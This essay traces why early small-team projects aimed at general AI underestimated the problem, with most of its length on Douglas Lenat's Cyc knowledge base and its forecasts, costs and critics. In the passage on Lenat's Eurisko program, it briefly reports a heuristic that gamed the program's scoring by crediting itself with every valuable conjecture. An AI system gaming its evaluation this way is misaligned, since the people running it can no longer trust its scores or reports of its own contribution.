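# Why early small-team projects to build general AI underestimated the problem

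## What the early projects tried to build, and the ideas they started from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Nearly all working AI before 2012 was narrow. A chess program could only play chess, and a medical program could only diagnose infections. From the 1980s to about 2012, a few small groups tried to build AGI, mostly by designing a mind themselves and writing it as software. Several of their founders expected to succeed within about ten years on a few million dollars a year, but none did.

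### Ten people for two months

Researchers have estimated the work of building AI in people and months since the field got its name. In August 1955, four researchers proposed "a 2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence" for the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Its seven topics included language, abstraction, self-improvement and "neuron nets". The researchers expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems if a well-chosen group worked on them together for a summer. The planned study amounted to less than two years of work for one person.

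In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had made an earlier and much larger estimate, guessing that sixty programmers working for fifty years could produce a machine able to pass for a person in typed conversation. The roboticist Brooks (2018), in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, calculates that this is 3,000 person-years and remarks that many modern software systems have taken far more. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because Turing estimated the effort for the whole job and the Dartmouth group only for a start on it.

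I think the proposers' diagnosis matters more than their headcount.

McCarthy and colleagues granted that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they said "the major obstacle" was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". The world then had a handful of digital computers, and none had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory. If programming is the bottleneck, a project needs a few very good people more than a bigger machine. Most of the later small projects started from some version of this view.

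The summer did not test the plan, because ten people never spent two months on the problem. John McCarthy, who had the idea for the summer project, recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the group asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and got $7,500. Some invitees never came, and almost all the others made short visits that only partly overlapped. He wrote that "there was no real joint work."

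### Forecasts before and after 1973

Early optimism extended well beyond Dartmouth, though some of the most-quoted evidence for it is poor. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker then studying the risks of advanced AI, and placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would reach and pass human intelligence around 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. That estimate was far more than the small groups later had. Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth organizers, wrote in 1967 that the problem would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But the notorious promise of average human intelligence in "three to eight years" comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. Minsky denied making it, and another researcher interviewed for the article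 said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context.

After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Many already thought it was distant in 1972, when a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field found that 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser used has only three entries from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men got their dates by projecting when computer power would reach an estimate of the brain's. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years.

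The count of three is a minimum, since Muehlhauser found other forecasts that the collection lacked. The collection also leans towards one social circle. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) assembled it, and 18 of its 65 forecasts come from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s. Even so, according to the histories he read, most AI researchers had grown wary of such predictions by the mid-1970s. Anyone who predicted in 1999 or 2005 that human-level AI would arrive within a decade was going against the habits of the field.

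### Rules, symbols and brittleness

AI funding returned in the early 1980s for a less ambitious product, the expert system. This was a program that held a specialist's knowledge of one subject, usually as a long list of if-then rules. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of those years was mostly about products like this and had little to do with general intelligence.

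Expert systems belong to symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to explicit symbols, most of them written by people. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its main founders, had tried this approach on general problem-solving long before. Their General Problem Solver split a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel object that such puzzles are not really general problems, because the program learned nothing from them.

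Newell and Simon set out the theory behind these projects in a 1975 lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change and destroy those expressions. Their hypothesis was that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", meaning action of the same scope as a human being's. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people can organise any symbol system "of sufficient size" to show general intelligence. They presented this as an empirical claim that could turn out false.

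The second half of the hypothesis encouraged small groups because an ordinary computer running an ordinary programming language is already very nearly a physical symbol system. The builder needs only the right organisation, not a new kind of machine. The hypothesis does not specify how large "sufficient size" is.

MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Each of its rules paired a pattern with an action, which the program carried out when the pattern matched the facts it had collected about the patient. On these infections it scored better than practising physicians and as well as specialists. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, gave an example from outside this area. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else.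 The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but they could not refer to death.

McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no sign when they reach its limits. He argued that they lacked common sense, which had proved very difficult to write down in formal terms.

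One response was to write the knowledge down anyway. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named brittleness and the amount of labour required as the main limits on large software. Their project, Cyc, aimed to remove the brittleness with an enormous knowledge base, a store of facts and rules in a formal language that a program can reason over.

Others thought the missing piece was a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support all of a mind's abilities, with knowledge added on top. Soar, which Newell helped to start, matters most for general AI, but the idea is quicker to explain with a related system called ACT-R. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes ACT-R as applying if-then rules to the contents of a few short-term stores. When several rules fit at once, an equation estimates the cost and benefit of each, and the system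 runs the one with the best balance. A psychologist who wants to model how people remember a list of words adds knowledge about that task without changing the architecture.

### Why neural networks looked like a dead end

The Dartmouth list included neural networks, the method that eventually prevailed. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which its makers tune on examples instead of setting by hand. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function.

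Training sets the weights. The programmer feeds in an example, say a photograph whose correct label is "cat", and measures the error E between the network's output and that label. Each weight w then moves in the direction that reduces the error, from w to w − η·∂E/∂w, where ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes and η is a small step size. Back-propagation efficiently computes all of these rates in one pass, from the output layer back to the input. The procedure repeats over many examples.

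For decades, neural networks gave little reason to expect a general intelligence. In 1963 Claude Shannon, another of the Dartmouth four, pointed out that simulated networks had at most a few thousand neurons, while he put the brain's total at ten billion (the modern count is 86 billion). He added that nobody would know how to wire up ten billion. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of the simplest networks, and conjectured, wrongly, that networks with more layers would share them. Interest and funding fell sharply. According to *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018), the pessimism had a real basis, because researchers had no strong method for training the hidden layers between input and output.

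Back-propagation filled that gap in the 1980s, but interest sank again in the 1990s. Networks with many layers remained hard to train, and *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017) also points to competition from support vector machines, a rival method with a firmer mathematical footing. The hardware was also unsuitable. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) adds that researchers misapplied statistical results to conclude that a very large network would inevitably overfit, meaning it would fit its training examples closely but fail on new ones. They therefore kept their networks small and didn't find out what large ones could do.

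Opinion turned in favour of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, in 2012. That year, a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin over programs that relied on hand-designed features. *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) attributes deep learning's success to back-propagation, graphics chips that made the calculations practical, and huge collections of labelled data. A group starting out in 1990 could have used back-propagation, but would not have had the chips or the data. The scaling laws that let researchers predict how much a larger network would improve came later still.

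The founders of AGI projects mostly shared the general view. Pennachin and Goertzel surveyed the field in the 2000s and found that most ambitious attempts had been symbolic and that neural networks had inspired fewer "frontal assaults on the AGI problem".

### A name for the old goal

By then "AI" had come to mean narrow AI, and people who wanted to return to the original goal needed another word for it. The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland about future weapons and arms races. The paper had no influence on the researchers who made the term common. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better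 one. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The group took up the term at once, and Voss (2002) was already using it that August in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the same book.

The book came out in the middle of the decade. About 40 researchers attended a first workshop in 2006, annual conferences began in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. Brooks counted 47 papers in the journal's first ten years and saw no engineering in them that could lead to a general intelligence. He also objected to the label, because he thought general intelligence had always been the goal of AI researchers and a small group had made it look new. Wang says mainstream AI moved to special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s. The two accounts are compatible, since a researcher can privately hope for general intelligence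 while publishing on something else for thirty years. The scarcity of dated forecasts fits Wang's account, at least as a description of what people were willing to say in print.

Nobody settled what "general AI" meant. Wang lists several incompatible readings of the word "general", and Fortune (2026) described a DeepMind paper as the latest in a string of attempts to measure intelligence more rigorously. The fairest way to judge an early project is therefore by the goal its founders set.

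### What counts as small

A small-team project here means an attempt at general AI by a few to about a hundred people, on a budget far below that of a large industrial programme. The upper limit is loose. Lenat (1995) described dozens of people entering knowledge into Cyc, which Pennachin and Goertzel considered probably the largest symbolic AI effort in existence, and a company called Webmind reached about 130 employees. Both are small compared with today's leading laboratories, which employ thousands, and with Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years, which a staff of fifty would need sixty years to complete.

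Comparing such different projects requires the same four facts about each: the plan, the forecast, the resources and the result. The plan is what the group meant to build and why its members thought that would be enough. Resources are money, people and, where recorded, compute, the amount of calculation available to the system. The result is what existed at the end, measured against the plan, with useful by-products counted separately.

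Some founders predicted the year they would achieve general AI, some never gave a date, and others made forecasts that depended on a stated condition, usually funding. When the funding never arrived, the passing of the date does not refute the forecast, but it does not support the founder's confidence either.

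## Cyc: writing down common sense by hand

Cyc was an attempt to type into a computer the things everybody knows, such as that people have to be awake to eat. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist known for two programs that produced discoveries, started it in 1984 and worked on it until he died in 2023. By then the project had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat thought this tedious work was necessary because of his experience with the two earlier programs.

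### Two programs that ran dry

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford in 1976. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to try a slightly looser version of any concept that had very few examples. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored by how worthwhile they looked, and always ran the highest-scoring one. A task might fill in examples, define a new concept or add more tasks to the list. AM arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

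Then AM drifted into elementary arithmetic, and eventually no task on its list scored above 200. Lenat could revive it by adding heuristics, but never for long. In his later explanation, each interesting discovery had drawn on about 24 heuristics, and each heuristic had contributed to about 24 discoveries. Multiplying either total by 24 gives the same number of contributions, so there were about as many discoveries as heuristics. AM could not invent heuristics, so a few hundred of them could lead to only a few hundred discoveries.

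How much of this AM did alone is uncertain. Lenat watched the runs, and when he recognised a new concept as the prime numbers he gave it that name. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the published description was too vague for anyone to rebuild the program, and Lenat never released the code. He conceded some of their points and offered his own diagnosis. He had written AM in the programming language Lisp, where a small random change to a mathematical function often gives another sensible function, but a small random change to a heuristic nearly always gives nonsense.

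Lenat therefore built Eurisko, which could invent and revise its own heuristics in a language he had designed for the purpose. It became famous for winning a national tournament of the game Traveller in 1981. Players designed a fleet on a fixed budget, and most brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's design had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and loaded with small missiles. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat won again in 1982 with a different fleet. He credited himself with 60% of the first win and the program with 40%, because he went through its output every morning and deleted the bad ideas. One bad heuristic got almost the maximum score by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable conjecture. On other nights Eurisko came to rate avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries, so it shut itself down.

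Eurisko also stopped making progress, because its methods for inventing heuristics depended on higher-level heuristics that Lenat had supplied, and these were exhausted after a dozen or so uses. He decided that people avoid this problem by drawing analogies from an enormous stock of everyday knowledge. A doctor who is out of ideas, for example, can think of the disease as an enemy army and try to contain it. "Learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows," Lenat wrote in 1995, so a program that starts with almost no knowledge can learn very little.

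That is a lot to infer from two programs by the same person, and others drew different conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had then wasted his life on Cyc. He thought Eurisko lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own theory of the failure, which Hanson found quite plausible. The question between them was whether the missing ingredient was a few general principles or, as Lenat believed, millions of particular facts.

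### Priming the pump

Lenat thought a machine would need common sense before it could learn facts by reading. His favourite illustration was a pair of sentences, "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box." A reader knows that the first pen is an enclosure and the second a writing instrument because boxes don't fit inside writing instruments. A program without that knowledge cannot tell which meaning to store, so it cannot learn about boxes and pens from the sentences. He thought learning from examples was circular in the same way.

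Lenat planned to break this circle by having people write down enough common sense for the program to begin to understand ordinary text. It would then learn by reading, and each fact it took in would make the next one easier to interpret. Lenat called the manual stage priming the pump. Once Cyc had caught up with what people have written, it would run experiments to find out what nobody knew. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed that a useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge built in. He placed Lenat's method of stating facts in logic and chaining them together in a tradition that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised.

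Lenat and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the plan in 1985. The most important was that AI researchers had long "understood enough about representation and inference" to do the job, but nobody had done it. They called this hypothesis both extremely humble and extremely brash. They also acknowledged that parts of the project might fail. A decade later, Lenat wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun it "knowing we had little chance of success".

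Lenat's employer, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas, supported Cyc for ten years. American companies had formed this research consortium in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme. Cyc received the funding that Lenat's early forecasts depended on, so its outcome is a fair test of them.

### What a sentence leaves unsaid

The first encyclopedia article the team encoded was a three-sentence entry on coke, the fuel. It was easy to record what the article stated, which was that coke is grey, hard, porous and mostly carbon, and that metalworkers use it in smelting. It was harder to record what the writer had left out. For example, half a lump of coke is still coke, fuels store energy for release at another time or place, and people turn coal into coke and ore into metal because the products are worth more than the ingredients. The team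 had expected the missing knowledge to be about physics and was surprised at how much of it concerned money and motives.

Statements that seemed simple could also have several meanings. "Grebes have small wings" might compare a grebe's wings with a metre stick, with the wings of other water birds or with the rest of its body. Lenat and his colleagues found six readings and gave each its own formal relation.

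John McCarthy supplied their best-known example: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." The reader understands at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about the death, though neither sentence mentions it. To reach the same conclusion, a program needs to have the following:

- People react to an event only if they are aware of it, and to be aware of it they must be alive.
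- A person lives for one continuous stretch of time and can't be in two places at once.
- News of famous people spreads, especially to those with a close interest in them, and an old enemy counts.

People would expect Wellington to have heard of Napoleon's death, but not of the death of Napoleon's barber on the same day. To explain the difference, the Cyc team had to work out why people pass on news, and ended up drafting a tree of human goals with survival and emotional well-being near the top. Lenat later recalled covering about 150 feet of wall with paper charts for such examples.

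The same kind of knowledge was meant to cure brittleness. Suppose a medical program has the rule that if the doctor asked "Do you have x?" and the patient answered yes, then the patient has x. The program doesn't know what doctors or questions are, so its builders must add every exception by hand as the mistakes come in. In the 1985 design, Cyc would make the person entering the rule connect each term to general knowledge. A medical interview is a kind of questioning, which is a kind of communicating, and it relies on memory. The entry for communicating includes conditions, such as that the listener can understand the message and the speaker wants to send it, and the entry for remembering requires accuracy. Cyc would negate these conditions one by one to list ways the rule could fail, without a medical expert having to think of them: the patient misunderstood the question, did not want to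 answer truthfully, or remembered wrongly.

Cyc's later formal language is called CycL. Three assertions in it, slightly simplified, look like this:

```
(#$isa #$Socrates #$MaleHuman)
(#$genls #$MaleHuman #$Human)
(#$implies (#$isa ?X #$Human) (#$Mortal ?X))
```

The sign `#$` marks a fixed term, and `?X` is a variable that can stand for anything. The first line means that Socrates is a member of the collection of male humans, and the second means that every male human is a human. The third is a rule that if X is a human, X is mortal. An inference program combines the first two lines to find that Socrates is a human, substitutes Socrates for X in the third, and concludes that he is mortal. Cyc can print such a chain of steps to justify its answer.

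### The arithmetic of 1985

Lenat and his colleagues based their schedule on a one-volume desk encyclopedia with about 30,000 articles, most a single paragraph long. They planned to sort the articles into roughly 400 types and, by 1988, encode one article of each type by hand, along with all the underlying common sense. Between 1988 and 1993, 10 to 50 lightly trained staff would add the other 99% by copying and editing existing entries. To enter Britannia metal, for example, someone would copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differed.

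The Cyc researchers assumed that each person would finish one paragraph a day, which they called conservative. At that rate, 30,000 paragraphs would take 30,000 working days, or 150 person-years at about 200 working days a year. Ten to fifty people working for five years would supply 50 to 250 person-years, a range that includes this estimate. But the estimate covered only the copying stage. The researchers expected to encode the first 1% of the articles and the first half of the common sense themselves, at a much slower pace, and did not convert that work into person-years.

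The project depended on the assumption that later articles would need few new common-sense entries. In late 1985 an average article still required dozens. The team guessed that the number would level off at about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles, since an article on panthers should need little beyond what the one on lions had supplied. At that rate, 30,000 articles would add about 3,000 entries, compared with about 720,000 if each article kept needing two dozen. The team knew how much depended on this rate and proposed to track it as a measure of progress. They wrote that if they could not encode one article of each type within a few years, it would be time to rethink the whole project.

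The choice of encyclopedia mattered almost as much. By the team's comparison, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had nine times as many articles as the encyclopedia they chose, and its articles were five times as long. At the same pace, encoding it would have taken 6,750 person-years.

Early published estimates range from 150 to 350 person-years. A 1986 Time-Life book reported Lenat's figure as 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which he wrote with the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, estimated about 200 person-years. Much later accounts say he expected 1,000 person-years from the beginning, and probably 2,000. The 2,000 figure is close to what the project used, but the 1985 article contains nothing like it, and the later accounts may reflect hindsight.

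Lenat also organised a discussion of how many concepts the finished system would need, and several rough methods gave about a million. Alan Kay, a computer pioneer, multiplied 30,000 articles by 30 concepts each and got 900,000. Marvin Minsky allowed four new concepts for each waking hour up to the age of 21 and got 800,000. Another argument assumed that the brain has a trillion cells and that each handles a single step between two concepts. A million concepts make a trillion ordered pairs, so this also gave a million. With the modern count of neurons, the same reasoning gives about 290,000. Because the estimates agreed, the number looked more certain than the inputs justified.

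### A new language by 1990

Two parts of the 1985 plan did not last, and the first was working through an encyclopedia. By 1990 Lenat's team had concluded that Cyc needed the knowledge an encyclopedia leaves out, which Lenat called the white space around the print. They stopped working through the articles and concentrated on that knowledge instead. This was probably right, but it left them without a way to measure progress, because an encyclopedia has a fixed number of articles and nobody knows how much knowledge it leaves out.

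The second was the language used to store knowledge. The original Cyc used frames, which resemble index cards with labelled slots, such as a card for coke with a slot for its colour. Lenat explained in 1995 that a slot links two things, so it is clumsy for a relation among three, as in "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio." Frames also handled beliefs about other people's wishes, words like "every", and statements about other statements badly. The team moved to predicate calculus, the standard language of formal logic, with extensions for expressing statements about relations and assertions.

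Even in logic, the obvious way to represent a fact could be wrong. A relation called "give" among John, Mary and the book can represent "John gave Mary a book", but it has no place for the fact that this happened last August in the library. Cyc's staff adopted a solution from the philosopher Donald Davidson and treated the giving itself as a thing, an event with a giver, a receiver and an object. They could then attach any number of further assertions to it.

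The Cyc team also stopped using numerical estimates of certainty. In the early system, each assertion had a number for how likely it was to be true. Because dozens of people made up these numbers for hundreds of thousands of assertions, comparing the numbers was meaningless. In the new system, most assertions were true by default, a few explicitly stated that one thing was likelier than another, and the program weighed arguments for and against a conclusion.

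Contexts were the other large addition. They were needed because the truth of a common-sense statement can depend on the circumstances. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, except in an operating theatre, and in total darkness they can see neither. The staff put each assertion into one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. They could then record physics as a small child understands it, or a story with vampires in it, without contradicting the rest of Cyc.

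Reports from those years describe strange gaps in Cyc's knowledge. One researcher had translated "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward". A separate rule held that anyone who falls into a river, cannot swim and has no friends nearby will drown. Since gravity has no arms to swim with and no friends, the program concluded that gravity had drowned. Cyc also concluded that a melted bronze statue was still a statue, because it had an assertion that bronze stays bronze when it melts but none about statues. Someone could correct each error by adding one assertion, but only after noticing it.

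The 1985 assumptions mostly left out speed. A fully general inference program can in principle use any assertion in the knowledge base, so it is slow when there are millions. Lenat gave up completeness, the guarantee of finding every conclusion that follows, to get an expressive language and tolerable speed. His programmers then wrote special-purpose inference modules, each fast on one kind of problem. There were two in 1986, 20 by 1990 and more than 1,100 in the end. By 2007 they had noticed that the system ran faster with its most general module switched off, and from 2010 they left it off. The claim that researchers already understood enough about representation and inference turned out to be wrong about both.

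### The dates move

Lenat's team reported in 1989 that it had entered about a million assertions, which it estimated to be 0.1% of common sense. It expected Cyc to start learning mainly by reading in 1995, once the share had reached 10% to 50%. To reach even 10%, the staff would have had to increase the total a hundredfold by hand in about five years. In a book also published in 1989, the team expected that by around 2000 nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc on it.

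In 1995, after the move to the new language, the knowledge base still had about a million hand-written assertions, the product of a person-century of work. MCC was winding down, and Lenat turned the project into a company, Cycorp. Symbolic AI was by then out of fashion. Lenat observed that the rest of the field had become pessimistic, while his own hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years were "very high". He made further forecasts to journalists and in articles.

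| When Lenat forecast it | What he expected | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | An encoded desk encyclopedia and the common sense beneath it | About 1995 |
| 1989–1991 | Enough knowledge for Cyc to learn mainly by reading | 1994 or 1995 |
| 1995 | Real progress in language understanding and learning | About 2005 |
| Late 1990s | A "generally intelligent artifact" | 2020 or 2025 |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions, as many as a typical person's | 2007 |
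| 2001 | Everything people have written, then new experiments | About 2011 |

The estimate of how much knowledge Cyc needed to reach critical mass also rose. Lenat's 1995 account of the original plan put it at a million assertions. A journalist who interviewed him in 1991 reported a break-even point of about 10 million. Ten years later, the target for human-level knowledge was 100 million. Cyc passed the first two figures without the change expected at those points.

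The 2001 forecasts relied on volunteers. Cycorp released a small part of the knowledge base, OpenCyc, and Lenat expected the public to be entering 10 million assertions in 2002. The knowledge base then held about 1.5 million. In 2005 the company added an online game in which players marked statements true or false. OpenCyc had its last release in 2012, and Cycorp stopped distributing it in 2017, saying that people mistook it for the whole system. ResearchCyc, a larger version for researchers, closed around 2019. According to WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), the full system had 15 million rules by then. Lenat had hoped to pass that total within a couple of years, but it took about fifteen.

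### What one person's knowledge would cost

Lenat's team reported that entering a single rule took about 80 minutes, including the interviews beforehand and the testing afterwards. At that pace, a hundred million rules would take about 133 million hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is roughly 67,000 person-years, more than 400 times the 1985 estimate.

The figure is too pessimistic. At 80 minutes each, the 30 million assertions that Cyc eventually had would have taken 20,000 person-years. The project took 2,000, an average of eight minutes per assertion. At that rate, 100 million assertions would take about 6,700 person-years and, at Cycorp's typical $100,000 per person-year, cost $670 million. That is still several decades of work for a company with a staff of between 50 and 200.

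The cost of an assertion also fell, from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. This is the best numerical evidence that some of Lenat's mechanism worked, since the mechanism should make assertions cheaper. But the timing suggests a different cause. Cycorp turned to commercial work in those years, and a bank's written procedures are much easier to formalise than a child's understanding of liquids.

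Lenat himself argued that the number of assertions is a poor measure of knowledge, and he called the exact count a red herring. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations. Instead of storing a million separate rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons", it used a single assertion that different occupations seldom overlap. So Cyc's growth from one million assertions to 30 million does not show how much closer it came to a person's knowledge. The estimate that a person's knowledge amounts to 100 million assertions is no more reliable.

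### Reading did not arrive

In 2016 Lenat declared the knowledge base essentially finished and said that most of what remained belonged to specialities such as finance or cancer medicine. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a new company, Lucid, would sell systems built on it, including a personal assistant that would make fewer foolish mistakes than Siri. Under the original plan, Cyc should have been reading on its own by the time its knowledge base was this complete.

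The obstacle was turning English into CycL. Turning CycL into English was easy, because each term in the knowledge base could be stored with its English word and a few grammar rules could build the sentences. That worked by about 2000. In 1994 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha had reported that Cyc could parse the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*. But a sentence can be parsed correctly and still be translated wrongly. In 2006 a system proposed new assertions from text and used Cyc to check them, and human reviewers judged about half of the sentences it produced correct. At that rate somebody has to read everything, which is the labour the pump was meant to end. In 2023 Lenat still described people checking every assertion by hand before it was added to Cyc.

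Language models trained on large amounts of text, with no hand-written common sense, now routinely solve problems like the pen-and-box one. Lenat had argued in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together cannot solve them. He may still have been right about what understanding requires, since the models may have acquired something like his common sense in training, but their success shows that nobody had to write it down first.

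### What customers bought

Total spending on Cyc had reached about $60 million by 2002, including about $25 million from the US military. In 2005 Cycorp got roughly half its revenue from government agencies. The company was profitable, had no debt and belonged to its employees. Lenat admitted that this independence meant "we have had to tack with the funding winds," and he thought perhaps half of the money moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

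Most of the contracts involved finding or combining information. The search engine Lycos used Cyc to work out which meaning of an ambiguous search term a user meant, and drug companies used it to manage their vocabularies of chemicals. From 2004 to 2008 Cycorp ran a Terrorism Knowledge Base for the US government, which covered more than 2,000 people and 6,500 attacks. An analyst typed a question in English, Cyc offered fragments of possible meanings, and the analyst clicked on the right ones before it searched for an answer. WIRED also reported that Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor its computer systems and that the National Security Agency, judging by a document that Edward Snowden leaked, had tried it on international communications.

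Cyc's work with the Cleveland Clinic offers the best case for a general knowledge base. Doctors there wanted to select patients for research with requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). MIT Technology Review noted that the system would also give its chain of reasoning for each patient it picked. Cycorp had to add about 120,000 assertions for the project, but Lenat said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the knowledge base. If so, two decades of general work had greatly reduced the work this project needed. The 95% figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show whether a smaller purpose-built system could have answered the same questions.

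Some former Cycorp employees had the same doubt. Posting anonymously on the web forum Hacker News, they praised the company's intellectual life and its progress on large-scale inference. They also said that programmers wrote special code for a customer's problem the night before a demonstration, and that Lenat then credited the answer to general reasoning. These accounts are hearsay, but they fit the growth from two inference modules to more than a thousand. They also fit Lenat's own description of the business at a 2018 meeting of expert-system veterans: "We are the last surviving large expert system company."

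### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders had few chances to examine the system. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, saw a demonstration in 1994 and published his notes. By then Cyc could search a set of pictures by the meaning of their captions, such as "A girl is on a white lounge chair," which staff had translated into its formal language, CycL. In a demonstration from the same period, a request for an adventurous man brought up a picture of a rock climber, although the request and the caption shared no words. This was impressive in 1994, when searches matched words. But the sentences had been chosen and translated in advance, and the demonstrations did not include the harder step of turning unprepared English into CycL.

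Project Halo tested Cyc against two other systems. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could teach science and answer new questions, and in the early 2000s his company Vulcan paid three teams to show how far existing methods could go. The teams were Cycorp, which received about $700,000, the research institute SRI, and the German company Ontoprise. Each team had to encode the same 70 pages of an advanced high-school chemistry syllabus. Its system then had to answer exam questions it had not seen and explain each answer, and examiners marked both the answers and the explanations. All three systems performed at about the level of the median human candidate.

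This was a good result for the methods of symbolic AI but a disappointing one for Cyc, because its two rivals kept up with it without anything like its store of common sense. A defender could fairly object that everyday knowledge hardly matters in a closed subject like high-school chemistry, so the test missed Cyc's strength. But in the following twenty years, Cycorp published no result on a public benchmark that showed this strength.

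### The argument over Cyc's value

The harshest long assessment of Cyc is *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which Yuxi Liu, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, based on archival research into the company. Liu concluded that the project had failed as a route to general intelligence, that Lenat had repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came, and that Cyc's reputed intelligence gave it no visible advantage over ordinary data-integration software. Liu's main figures agree with what Lenat reported. The title of Lenat's 2022 history of the project includes "30-million-rule system", and the figure of 2,000 person-years also comes from his side. It is also fair to judge Cyc as a route to general intelligence, since Lenat's own goal was a machine that would learn by itself.

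Other critics complained mainly that they could not tell how well Cyc worked. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers largely sympathetic to symbolic methods, noted in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Davis wrote the next year that most of the field, including specialists in knowledge representation, regarded it as a very elaborate failure. He suggested that Cycorp design its own test, as IBM had done when it entered Watson in a television quiz, because passing even a self-chosen test would be better than nothing.

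Marcus nevertheless joined Lenat in 2023 to write the fullest defence, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which came out weeks before Lenat's death. They argued that language models write fluently but reason unreliably and cannot show where a conclusion came from, while Cyc reasons in explicit steps that a person can check. They proposed combining the two. A language model might translate English into CycL, for instance, and Cyc might test the model's statements against its assertions. The proposal is reasonable, but it reverses Lenat's original plan, in which hand-written knowledge would make reading possible. Now a system that had learned to read without that knowledge would read for Cyc.

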